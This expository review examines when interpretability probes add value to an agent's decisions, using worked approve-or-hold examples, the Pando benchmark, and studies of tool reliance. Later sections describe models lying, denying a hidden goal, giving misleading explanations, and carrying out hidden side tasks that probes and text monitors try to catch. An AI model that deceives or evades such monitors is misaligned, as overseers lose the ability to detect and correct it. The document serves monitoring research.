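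Blackwell also proved that if probe A is more informative than probe B, then A together with the agent's reading is more informative than B together with the same reading. This holds when, given the truth, each probe's errors are independent of the agent's reading. Otherwise, the more informative probe may add less, because it may mostly repeat information already in that reading.

### Value available and value realised

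The value available to the agent in the example is 0.0945, which is how much it would gain by using the probe perfectly alongside its own reading. The value it realises depends on the rule it follows. The table compares four rules over the same 10,000 outputs, with gains measured against using the agent's own reading alone.

| What the agent does | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs held | Cost per output | Gain from the probe | Correct decisions |
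|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the probe | 200 | 450 | 0.245 | 0 | 93.5% |
| Follows only the probe | 100 | 900 | 0.19 | 0.055 | 90% |
| Holds when either flags | 20 | 1,305 | 0.1505 | 0.0945 | 86.75% |
| Holds only when both flag | 280 | 45 | 0.2845 | −0.0395 | 96.75% |

An agent that holds outputs only when both it and the probe flag them does worse than it would with no probe, because it approves outputs it would otherwise have held whenever the probe doesn't flag them. Yet it makes the largest share of correct decisions, so an experiment that measured uplift in accuracy would show a gain of 3.25 percentage points for this agent and a loss of 6.75 points for the agent that uses the probe best. An agent could decide this way even if it understood the probe perfectly. If it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, it will hold an output only when the output is more than 50% likely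 to be bad, which happens only when both flag it.

These figures assume that the agent makes good use of its own reading of the transcript. An agent that didn't could gain more than 0.0945. For example, one that ignored the transcript and held everything would gain 0.71 by switching to the probe. The ideal calculation sets a lower limit on the final loss, and a large measured gain may partly reflect a poor starting point.

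In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) divide the shortfall in realised value into two losses for people who make decisions from charts. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees only a participant's responses and knows how such responses have related to the truth. The amount by which this decision-maker could do better than the participant is optimisation loss, which arises because the participant failed to act on information contained in the responses. The remaining shortfall is belief loss, which arises because the participant did not respond differently to cases that the chart distinguishes.

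Their method works poorly when the agent can respond only with one of two actions. For the agent that holds only when both flag an output, the loss is 0.134 higher than the ideal. Only 3% of the outputs it approves are bad, so someone who sees only its decisions could not improve on them, and the whole shortfall looks like belief loss. But if the agent also gave a 17% probability that an output flagged only by the probe was bad, the ideal decision-maker would know to hold that output, and the same shortfall would turn out to be optimisation loss. For this reason, Wu and colleagues suggest asking for beliefs as well as decisions. The two losses also need different remedies, because an agent with the right probabilities needs to be told how bad each kind of error is, while one with the wrong probabilities needs better information about the probe.

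*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss differently. It covers a person who forms a judgement and then sees an AI system's recommendation, and it defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, even if the overall share is right.

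The approve-or-hold example shows how large discrimination loss can be. The agent and the probe disagree on 1,520 of the 10,000 outputs, and the best rule follows the probe in 1,035 of them, or 68%. An agent that followed the probe in a random 68% of disagreements would have the right level of reliance. But its average loss would still be about 0.208 per output, and it would realise only 40% of the available gain, which is less than it would by following the probe every time.

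Guo and colleagues found this kind of loss when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did over-rely on it, but this lowered their results only slightly. They lost far more by misjudging which questions to accept its answer on. The main estimation method tends to overstate what an ideal user could achieve, but a more conservative one led to the same conclusions.

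In some experiments, even an ideal user has almost nothing to gain from the extra information. In a study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little by combining the two judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together outperforming the AI alone. Wu and colleagues give a constructed example about salting a car park before a frost. An ideal participant would earn $0.92 per trial without looking at the forecast and $0.943 by using it perfectly. If participants ignored the forecast, the experimenters would learn little about how well the chart communicates it. Experimenters can calculate the possible gain beforehand and change the cases or costs if it is too small.

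### Evidence of unused value

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman later gave a way to estimate available value from data. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), they train one predictor of the truth on an agent's decisions alone and another on the decisions plus a signal. They then choose the best action under each prediction and compare the average payoffs. The difference is the value the signal could add to what the decisions already reflect. The estimate is reliable only if the predictors are well calibrated and not overfitted.

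The method was applied to an earlier experiment in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal user could have extracted from all the available information, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained.

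In one experiment, 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The two AI models tested were about equally accurate on their own, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One also used two features that the experimenters had made hard for people to interpret, so it could add more to people's own estimates. Measured in squared error, its available value was about 1.8 times that of the other model. The realised difference was much smaller. Across all conditions, the model with the hard-to-interpret features reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, and the other model reduced them by 5.96. When the display also highlighted the features through which the AI added new information, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points.

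Equal accuracy therefore did not mean equal usefulness, but people needed help to benefit much from the difference. The experimenters created the difference deliberately, so the result shows that such gaps can occur, but not how often they do in practice. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cautions that such measures describe what an ideal decision-maker could gain. A large unused value shows where there is room for improvement, but any particular explanation or instruction may still fail to produce that improvement.

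All these participants were people. The definitions apply equally to a language-model agent, because they require only its decisions, the truth and how bad each outcome is. However, its losses may be very different in size.

### A fixed rule that acts on a probe

Letting a fixed rule act on the probe can keep an agent's mistakes out of the measurement. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) did this with three small open models that solved mathematics problems and then judged whether their own answers were correct. The baseline score was the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no" in this self-judgement. The probe, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, took the model's activations at the same point as input and was trained on thousands of labelled answers. The rule sent the 5% of answers with the lowest scores for review.

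The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column shows the share of errors that a perfect score could catch, which is below 100% because there were more wrong answers than review slots.

| Model and problems | Wrong answers | AUROC, probe and self-judgement | Errors caught, probe and self-judgement | Most that 5% review could catch |
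|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.879, 0.848 | 48.7%, 26.3% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.858, 0.873 | 40.2%, 30.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.813, 0.697 | 22.7%, 12.0% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.914, 0.822 | 25.4%, 20.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.888, 0.848 | 17.0%, 15.7% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.865, 0.696 | 10.1%, 8.0% | 10% |

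The probe caught more errors in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The small gain for Llama on MATH is better than it looks, since almost every answer that the probe sent for review was wrong and no score could have done better. For Qwen on GSM8K, AUROC slightly favours the self-judgement, but the probe caught 9.3 points more of the errors. Gulati and Wunder explain this with an exact formula. If π₀ is the share of answers that are wrong,

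average share of errors caught over all review budgets = π₀/2 + (1 − π₀) × AUROC

AUROC weights review budgets of 5% and 80% equally. On GSM8K, the advantage of Qwen's probe shrank as the review budget grew, and at 20% there was no clear difference.

The value of catching more errors also depends on how many errors there are. If every review costs the same, the benefit of switching from self-judgement to the probe is the number of additional errors caught times the harm each would have done. The probe most increases the share of errors caught for Gemma on GSM8K, where it catches about 14 more errors per 1,000 answers. For Llama on the same problems, the share rises less than half as much, but the probe catches 19 more errors per 1,000 answers because Llama makes more mistakes.

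These results show that a probe can improve decisions when a fixed rule acts on its score. They do not show what the probe would add to the self-judgement, because the rule never used both scores together. They also do not show that the probe's whole advantage comes from access to activations, because only the probe had labelled examples. Gulati and Wunder say that a fairer test would train the same kind of classifier on the self-judgement score and other information available without activations.

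### Predicting an error and predicting a repair

Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to choose which problems got more computation. For each selected problem, the model produced five new solutions, and the most common answer replaced the original. Doing this for every problem raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5% to 89.5%, correcting 120 wrong answers but making 28 correct ones wrong. Gemma's accuracy rose only from 94.2% to 95.1%, with 19 answers corrected and 7 made wrong.

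When 10% of problems got the extra computation, choosing them with the probe instead of at random raised accuracy by 2.20 points for Llama and 0.89 for Gemma. Choosing by seven surface features of the written solution, such as its length and number of digits, achieved more than half of each gain without access to activations. Compared with the self-judgement, the probe added 1.22 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma, even though the probe's biggest advantage in catching errors when 5% of answers were reviewed was for Gemma on GSM8K. The two tests used different budgets and separately generated answers, so the contrast is only suggestive.

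We should expect such differences because more computation helps only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. If a model makes the same mistake every time, five new attempts will repeat it, and the computation is wasted even though the probe correctly identified the error. If the answer is already correct, new attempts can only do harm. The best rule would therefore rank problems by the expected change in correctness, while the probe ranks them by the chance that the current answer is wrong.

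Llama got about 229 of 1,308 problems wrong, and extra computation repaired 120 of those answers. A 10% budget covers 131 problems. A perfect error detector that couldn't distinguish repairable errors from the rest would select 131 wrong answers, but only about 69 would be repaired. A selector given the outcomes in advance would repair all 120. The real probe achieved 26% of that selector's gain. A probe's value therefore depends on the action it guides, and a developer who wants to guide repairs should train it to predict which answers extra computation will repair.

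### When the probabilities change

An ideal decision-maker knows the probe's current error rates, but a real user knows only the rates from past tests. Gulati and Wunder trained each probe on one problem set and tested it on the other. In all six cases, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the same set it was tested on. The self-judgement, which needs no training, had a higher AUROC than the transferred probe in five of the six. The numerical precision of the models' weights and the maximum answer length changed along with the problems, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes. Gulati and Wunder recommend retesting the probe on labelled answers after any such change, and using the self-judgement where retesting isn't possible.

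In the approve-or-hold example, a drop of similar size would remove all of the probe's value. Suppose its detection rate falls from 90% to 60% and its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, which lowers its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.65. When the agent's reading clears an output, an alarm now raises the probability that the output is bad to only 4.5%, which is below the threshold for holding it. When the agent's reading flags an output, that probability is still about 50% without an alarm. An ideal decision-maker would therefore ignore the probe and have an expected loss of 0.245. An agent that still held an output whenever either its reading or the probe flagged it would have an expected loss of 0.38, because that rule was right for the old error rates but not the new ones.

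## What a tool adds to the evidence the agent already has

The probe in the approve-or-hold example was worth 0.0945 to an agent that also read the transcript, if the two made errors independently. In practice, a probe and an agent often make errors on the same cases because both respond to the same clues. If apologetic wording triggers the probe and also makes the agent suspicious, most of the probe's alarms will repeat a conclusion the agent has already reached.

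### Incremental information

Incremental information is what a tool's output says about the answer beyond what the agent's other evidence already says. The usual measure is conditional mutual information. If y is the truth, S the tool's output and T the agent's other evidence,

I(y; S | T) = H(y | T) − H(y | S, T)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a question whose answer is certain has none. The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the agent has taken in its own evidence, and the second is what remains once it has the tool's output as well. If the output is equally likely for bad and good outputs that look the same to the agent, the two terms are equal and the tool adds nothing.

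In the example, 10% of outputs are bad, which is 0.469 bits of uncertainty per output. The probe alone removes 0.211 bits, and the agent's reading alone removes 0.214. If their errors are independent, adding the probe after the reading removes another 0.110 bits, about half as much as the probe removes alone.

Now suppose the probe flags every output that the agent flags, and some others. It still detects 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The table shows 10,000 outputs.

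| Agent's reading | Probe | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Probability of being bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Alarm | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| Clears | Alarm | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Clears | No alarm | 100 | 8,100 | 1.2% |

Holding is best above 9.1%, so the ideal decision-maker holds whenever the probe raises an alarm and can ignore the agent's reading. The probe is therefore worth 0.055, the least it can be worth to this agent, instead of 0.0945. Testing the probe alone could not reveal this difference, because its detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC are the same in both versions.

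The overlap reduces the incremental information by four fifths, from 0.110 to 0.022 bits, but reduces the tool's value by only about two fifths. Incremental information measures every reduction in uncertainty, while the loss falls only when new evidence changes the best action. Here, when the agent has cleared an output, an alarm raises the probability from 2.3% to 18%, which is enough to change the action. Incremental information therefore shows whether a tool could be useful to an agent, but not how useful it would be.

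### The most an ideal predictor can gain

As part of their benchmark Pando, Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how far a tool can raise accuracy. Let Acc*(T) be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses only the evidence T, and Acc*(S, T) that of the best predictor that also uses the tool's output. For a question with two answers,

0 ≤ Acc*(S, T) − Acc*(T) ≤ √( ½ I(y; S | T) )

with the information in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore S.

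The right-hand inequality follows from a bound on how much the tool can improve accuracy. If the evidence puts the probability of a "yes" at p, the best predictor gives the likelier answer and is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The tool's output moves p to q, which changes the probability of being right by at most |q − p|, so the average gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average size of the move. By Pinsker's inequality, each move is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, and the average divergence is exactly I(y; S | T), so the average gain is at most √(I(y; S | T)/2).

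The limit is most useful when it is zero, because a tool with no incremental information cannot help an ideal predictor. Above zero, the limit is loose. For the probe with independent errors, the limit is a gain of 19.6 percentage points, but the best achievable accuracy rises only from 93.5% to 96.75%. For the overlapping probe, the limit is 8.7 points, but the true gain is zero because an output that only the probe flags is still more likely to be good than bad. An experiment that counted correct decisions would show no uplift from this probe even with an ideal user, although the probe reduces the expected loss by 22%.

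Neither inequality applies to a real agent. The agent may fail to ignore a useless output, and it can gain more than the limit allows if an output leads it to make better use of evidence it already had.

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had an agent, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For each passage, the agent received readings from the internals of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as that model processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo substituted readings from a different passage without telling the agent. The agent still cited 9.65 items per report, compared with 10.13 when the readings came from the right passage. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 control reports at least 4 out of 5 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The agent could still get the policy right by reading the passage, but it did not detect that the readings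 were useless.

When Yoo added genuine readings to selected quotations and notes on the passage, the average usefulness score rose from 4.68 to 4.92, but misuse of evidence increased in all 60 cases. When the readings replaced the quotations and notes, usefulness fell to 4.00, and the score for tying claims to the passage fell from 4.52 to 3.25. The agent is small by current standards, so stronger agents may use the readings better.

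### When the transcript already determines the score

This definition is difficult to apply to probes because a model computes its activations from text. If the target model is fixed and the deciding agent has all the text that model read and wrote, then the text determines the probe's score. An ideal predictor could compute the score from that text, so the probe's incremental information is zero, however accurate the probe is.

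In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) discuss the same problem for probes that study grammar. Mutual information assumes unlimited computation, so an encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable original does. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure the information that a limited family of predictors, such as linear classifiers, can extract. They train one classifier on a baseline, such as the identity of a word, and another on the baseline plus the activations. The difference in performance estimates how much information the activations add for predictors of that kind.

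Training the second classifier on the activations alone would give a different answer. Activations that encoded part of speech only where the word leaves it ambiguous would predict worse than the word itself, but they would supply the information the word lacks. In ELMo, an older language model, the first layer led the second by 0.04 bits for broad parts of speech when the classifiers used activations alone, and by 0.02 bits when they also used the word.

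A probe can help a deciding agent in two ways. It can supply facts that the transcript leaves open, such as what the target model learned in training or wrote in hidden reasoning. It can also supply conclusions that the agent could in principle have drawn from the transcript but didn't. Agents should need less of the second kind of help as they get better at reading transcripts, but they still won't be able to recover facts that are absent from the text.

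### Pando: ten decisions and one tool

Pando tests tools on facts of the first kind, because each target model follows a rule that exists only in its weights. The rules are decision trees, in which the result of each check determines the next one. In one example, a model judges whether a request violates policy and answers "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each record has ten fields, five binary and five numerical, and a tree of depth d uses d of them.

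Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each on 100,000 decisions made by its own random decision tree. They trained 20 models for each combination of three subjects (buying a car, choosing a film and judging requests), four tree depths and three explanation conditions. A third of the models learned to follow each decision with a faithful explanation, a third with a confident explanation that cites entirely different fields, and a third learned to give only the decision.

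The deciding agent is a fixed pair of language models. GPT-5.1 sees ten records with the target model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same records, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new records. The table shows the share of new decisions that the pair predicted correctly. The last column shows how well GPT-5.1 identified the fields in the rule, measured by F1, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that it named.

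| Evidence added to the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, faithful | Accuracy, misleading | Right fields (F1), no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
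| Words closest to the activations | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |

Relevance patching is a form of gradient attribution with a modified backward pass. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another on the way to the output. The two gradient-based tools helped in every column. None of the other internal tools beat the agent without a tool by more than half a point of accuracy. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either side for accuracy and 3 to 4 points for F1.

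A tool added less when the agent had more decisions as evidence. For the models without faithful explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy by 10.1 to 10.3 points with three decisions, but by only 4.7 and 3.7 points with ten. The tool was the same, so it added less because the agent already had better evidence.

Some of the 4.7 points may come from making up for the agent's poor use of the ten decisions rather than from incremental information. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that conflict with the ten decisions and predicts by a vote among the rest. Without any tool, it predicted 77.1% of decisions for models that give no explanation and 78.5% for models that give misleading ones. The program has an advantage because it considers only trees, and the rule is a tree. Still, its results show that the ten decisions contained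 more information than GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 extracted from them. Relevance patching leads the program by 2.6 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Relevance patching helped much more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. It raised F1 by 16.8 points and accuracy by 4.7, and at depth 4 the gains were 22.7 and 3.6 points. Someone who knows the four fields in a depth-4 tree still needs the thresholds for its 15 tests and the outcome of every path to predict its decisions. GPT-5.1 also named only 46% of the right fields at depth 4, even with relevance patching, perhaps partly because the prompt told it to describe the rule as concisely as possible. A developer who tested the tool only on finding fields would fairly measure the evidence it supplies but greatly overestimate how much it improves predictions.

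Better prompts did little to change this. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the pipeline. After 78 experiments, its best version reached 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for plain relevance patching, a difference within the margin of error. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including some that used sparse-autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states.

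### What the tools measure

To explain why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into importance scores for the five two-valued fields of the 80 car models that give no explanation. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was scored, what value it had, and whether it belonged to that model's rule. The table gives the shares, with the second and third columns showing what each factor explains beyond those before it.

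| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives some field names high scores in every model, whatever the rule. Similarly, an autoencoder feature for BMW cars activates because the record mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the model's output. A description of that feature can be accurate and still add no information, because the agent has already read the record.

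When the scores are used to classify whether a field is in the rule, relevance patching has an average AUROC of 0.90, plain gradients 0.85, and the autoencoder methods about 0.50. This suggests that the autoencoders failed mainly because of the tools' output, not because of the agent. However, the scoring is crude. For most autoencoder methods, it counts the feature descriptions that mention a field, so it could miss subtler patterns.

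A probe can fail in the same way as the logit lens if it has learned to detect a text's topic rather than what the model is doing, though Zhong and colleagues did not test linear probes.

### When asking the model would have worked

For the bottom row of the accuracy table, the experimenters start the target model's answer with its own decision and the word "because", then let it continue. When the explanations are faithful, accuracy rises from 73.0% to 81.8%, a larger gain than any internal tool gives. When they are misleading, accuracy falls from 75.0% to 73.1%, and the agent names the falsely cited fields more often than other irrelevant ones.

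A tool can appear to reveal something hidden when plain questioning would have revealed it too. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. In their results, relevance patching achieved its largest gain, 6.4 points, on the models with faithful explanations. Without the questioning baseline, an experimenter would conclude that the tool is most valuable for models that will explain themselves if asked. To find out what the tool adds for these models, the experimenter would have to give one agent the explanations alone and another the explanations with the tool. The main experiment did not include this comparison.

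A similar confounder affects tools that describe activations in prose. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues retested two such tools in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using questions from earlier work, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target model's input. The better tool, a model trained to answer questions about activations, was right 64% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 61% on Ministral 8B. The same language models were right 64% and 68% of the time when given only the input text and the question. An agent with the transcript would therefore have gained nothing on average from the tool.

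In another test on Llama, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the tool for most kinds of question, so the tool's correct answers could come from the input text and the describing model's own knowledge. When the describing model had learned facts that the target model had not, its answers often reflected those facts.

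### Are planted rules too artificial?

One objection to Pando is that a small model with an arbitrary rule about car prices has little in common with a large model that hides a motive. Zhong and colleagues accept that success on their benchmark doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. They treat it as a sanity check and trust its negative results more than its positive ones, because a method that cannot beat simple baselines under controlled conditions is probably not ready for real audits. The gradient methods may have succeeded partly because each field has its own words in the input, which makes it easy to add up the scores for a field, but a hidden motive need not correspond to any particular words.

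This reply works only if a tool's task is easier in Pando than in a real audit, which is less clear for sparse autoencoders. Zhong and colleagues used existing autoencoders without retraining them on the 720 models, partly because of the cost and partly because retraining might leak further examples of the models' decisions. An autoencoder trained before a model learned its rule may have no feature for that rule, but it may well have one for a concept the model already had, such as fraud. In Anthropic's auditing game, investigators did use an autoencoder to get from an odd recipe to the planted biases.

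The negative results hold across different subjects and prompt formats, with one possible exception. When Zhong and colleagues mixed general web text into the training data, the agent reached 82.8% with the logit lens and 78.4% without a tool. This comparison covers only 60 models, so the difference could be due to chance. Pando is good evidence that off-the-shelf tools reveal little about a narrow, newly learned rule, but weaker evidence about behaviour that draws on concepts a model already has.

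### Probes compared with the text alone

The simplest way to check whether a probe adds information is to compare it with a classifier that sees the same text but no activations. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) includes such a classifier in a study of agents that ask needless questions. A user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, the workspace contains exactly one such draft, and the agent asks which draft the user means. Linear probes predicted whether the agent would ask or act, with an AUROC of at least 0.997 in each of five models.

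A baseline for one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.93 to 0.99 using only the words of the prompt and simple facts about the items, such as their position. The models always chose their most likely next word, so the prompt fully determined their choices, and a good enough predictor could work from the prompt alone, without activations. Zavattari and colleagues call the right interpretation of their probe results "deflationary". The gap between 0.99 and 1.0 could still matter to a user who needs very few false alarms, but a developer who reported only the probe's score would greatly overstate what the activations contributed.

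The probes were, however, useful for changing the model's behaviour. Zavattari and colleagues built a rule that shifted Qwen's activations towards acting whenever one probe indicated a clear request and another indicated that a question was coming. In three runs of 200 tasks, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions did not help. The experimenters used the probe's learned direction to determine where to intervene inside the model. A text classifier cannot provide that information, although it might have worked just as well for deciding when to intervene.

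Careful reading can also be an effective way to detect lies. The research group EleutherAI took part in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 competition to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Its text method used a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, split the reply into separate claims, and then decided whether the reply was deceptive. The method's average AUROC over two data sets and three model families was 0.926. Three probe baselines supplied for the competition averaged between 0.565 and 0.644.

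Adding internal signals to the text method raised the average AUROC to 0.945. One signal was the suspect model's preference for "no" over "yes" when shown its own conversation and asked whether the reply was honest. The other was a linear probe, which was used only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no claims to check. Because there were two signals, the small average gain cannot be credited to the probe alone. The AUROC rose in five of the six combinations of model and data set and fell from 0.923 to 0.905 in the sixth. These results also favour text readers, because many of the lies were false statements of fact that another model could check.

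EleutherAI then tested a case in which reading the reply should not help. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. It paired each question with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. Three judges still separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from similar text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to guess what another model knows. A deciding agent's evidence therefore includes what it already knows as well as what it reads, and the same probe may add less for an agent whose training resembles the target model's.

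*Would this change your answer?* also found that activation tools brought no improvement over reading the transcript when explaining ordinary model behaviour. The clearest evidence that a probe can add information comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them has. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, so a reader who doesn't know which model is which can only guess who is lying. A probe that reads many layers and tokens separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

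The same researchers found much smaller differences between probes and text monitors when agents carried out a hidden side task, which leaves traces in their actions. On the two benchmarks, the best text monitors had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976, only 0.010 and 0.004 below the best probes. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning or system prompts. The probes take far less compute to run, which may be reason enough to use them. How much they would add for an agent that already reads the actions depends on whether probes and monitors miss the same cases, and we can't tell that from separate AUROCs.

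## How language-model agents weigh an unreliable source

A probe that adds information improves a decision only if the agent uses it well, and an agent can fail to do so in four ways. It may never consult the probe. It may give the score too much weight, so that a false alarm overturns a sound judgement, or too little, so that a correct alarm changes nothing. Or it may read all the evidence correctly and still choose the wrong action. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from agents that use ordinary tools, such as web search, or take advice from another model.

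### What Bayes' rule requires

The odds that an output is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is good. If T is what the agent already knows from the transcript, Bayes' rule gives

odds after an alarm = odds given T × P(alarm | bad, T) / P(alarm | good, T)

If the probe and the agent err independently, the last ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the probe in the approve-or-hold example, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. When the agent's own reading clears an output, the output has a 2.3% probability of being bad, and an alarm should raise this to 17%. If there is no alarm, the agent should divide the odds by 9.

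The ratio changes when the probe's flags overlap with the agent's. Suppose again that the probe flags every output that the agent flags. Once the agent has flagged an output, the probability that it is bad is 64%, and the probe will raise an alarm whether the output is good or bad. The correct ratio is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 64%. An agent that multiplied the odds by 9 would count the same evidence twice and reach 94%. It would hold the output either way, but the error would matter if the agent could also shut down the target model and should do so only above 90%.

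The agent therefore needs to know the probe's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and how much its signal overlaps with the transcript. A single accuracy figure can't replace these. If 10% of outputs are bad, the probe in the example is right 90% of the time, but so is a probe that never raises an alarm.

A tool that names an answer, such as an activation oracle, needs a slightly different rule. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, consider a source that gives a correct answer with probability r. If it proposes v, the log-odds of v against another answer y should rise by

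log( r / (1 − r) ) − log ν(v | y)

where ν(v | y) is the chance that the source, when it errs and the truth is y, gives exactly v. An answer that the source often gives by mistake therefore deserves less weight than one it rarely gives by mistake, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

Experimenters usually tell agents none of these quantities. Some state a single accuracy figure, and a few spell out the source's full behaviour.

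### Failing to consult, and consulting needlessly

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates agents that never call a tool from agents that call it and ignore the result, two failures that final accuracy does not distinguish. It tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool whose answer contradicted what the models were likely to remember. Depending on the model, 12% to 29% of these tasks ended without a valid tool call. Seventeen of the models ignored the result in under 6% of tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 30%.

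Skipping a source is a mistake only if consulting it would have been worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests this judgment in 324 scenarios. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on its work, check it, help it or take over. The rules specify how the partner behaves, what each action reveals and all the costs, so Chu and Huang could compute exactly which action had the lowest expected total cost. Seven models chose the best action in 80.9% to 99.0% of decisions, averaged over 74 types of task. They made all three decisions correctly in 56.5% to 96.9% of scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on both measures.

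In 74 scenarios, the model could begin by paying to test one of two partners. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them. In the other 32, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would lower later losses by only 0.046. Altogether, the models bought 108 tests that were not worth the price, including 61 that were useless because no result could have led to a better decision. Skipping a worthwhile test was less common. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so most often, in 8 of the 42 scenarios.

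Chu and Huang also show that a model can change its action when the evidence calls for it and still not choose the best one. They gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in the process behind it. Sonnet changed its action in exactly the pairs where it should have, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 86.1% of pairs. After a partner's failure, for example, it correctly moved to a more protective contract but picked one that was more expensive than the risk justified.

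### Too much weight

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what three tools returned to 14 models and checked whether the false content reached the final answer. The tools were a web search for factual questions, a sub-agent that summarised documents, and a code executor for arithmetic. The false search answers were plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The false code results were off by a factor of up to two, and half also had the wrong sign. The table gives averages over the 14 models. The last column covers only items the model had answered correctly without the tool.

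| Tool | False content adopted | Correct answers overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this reliance is reasonable. Nobody had warned the agents that the tools might fail, and a search engine usually has more information than a model about recent events. The altered results for a question all contained the same false answer, so searching again was unlikely to expose it. The models adopted more false answers about facts that change quickly, as we would expect from a sensible agent.

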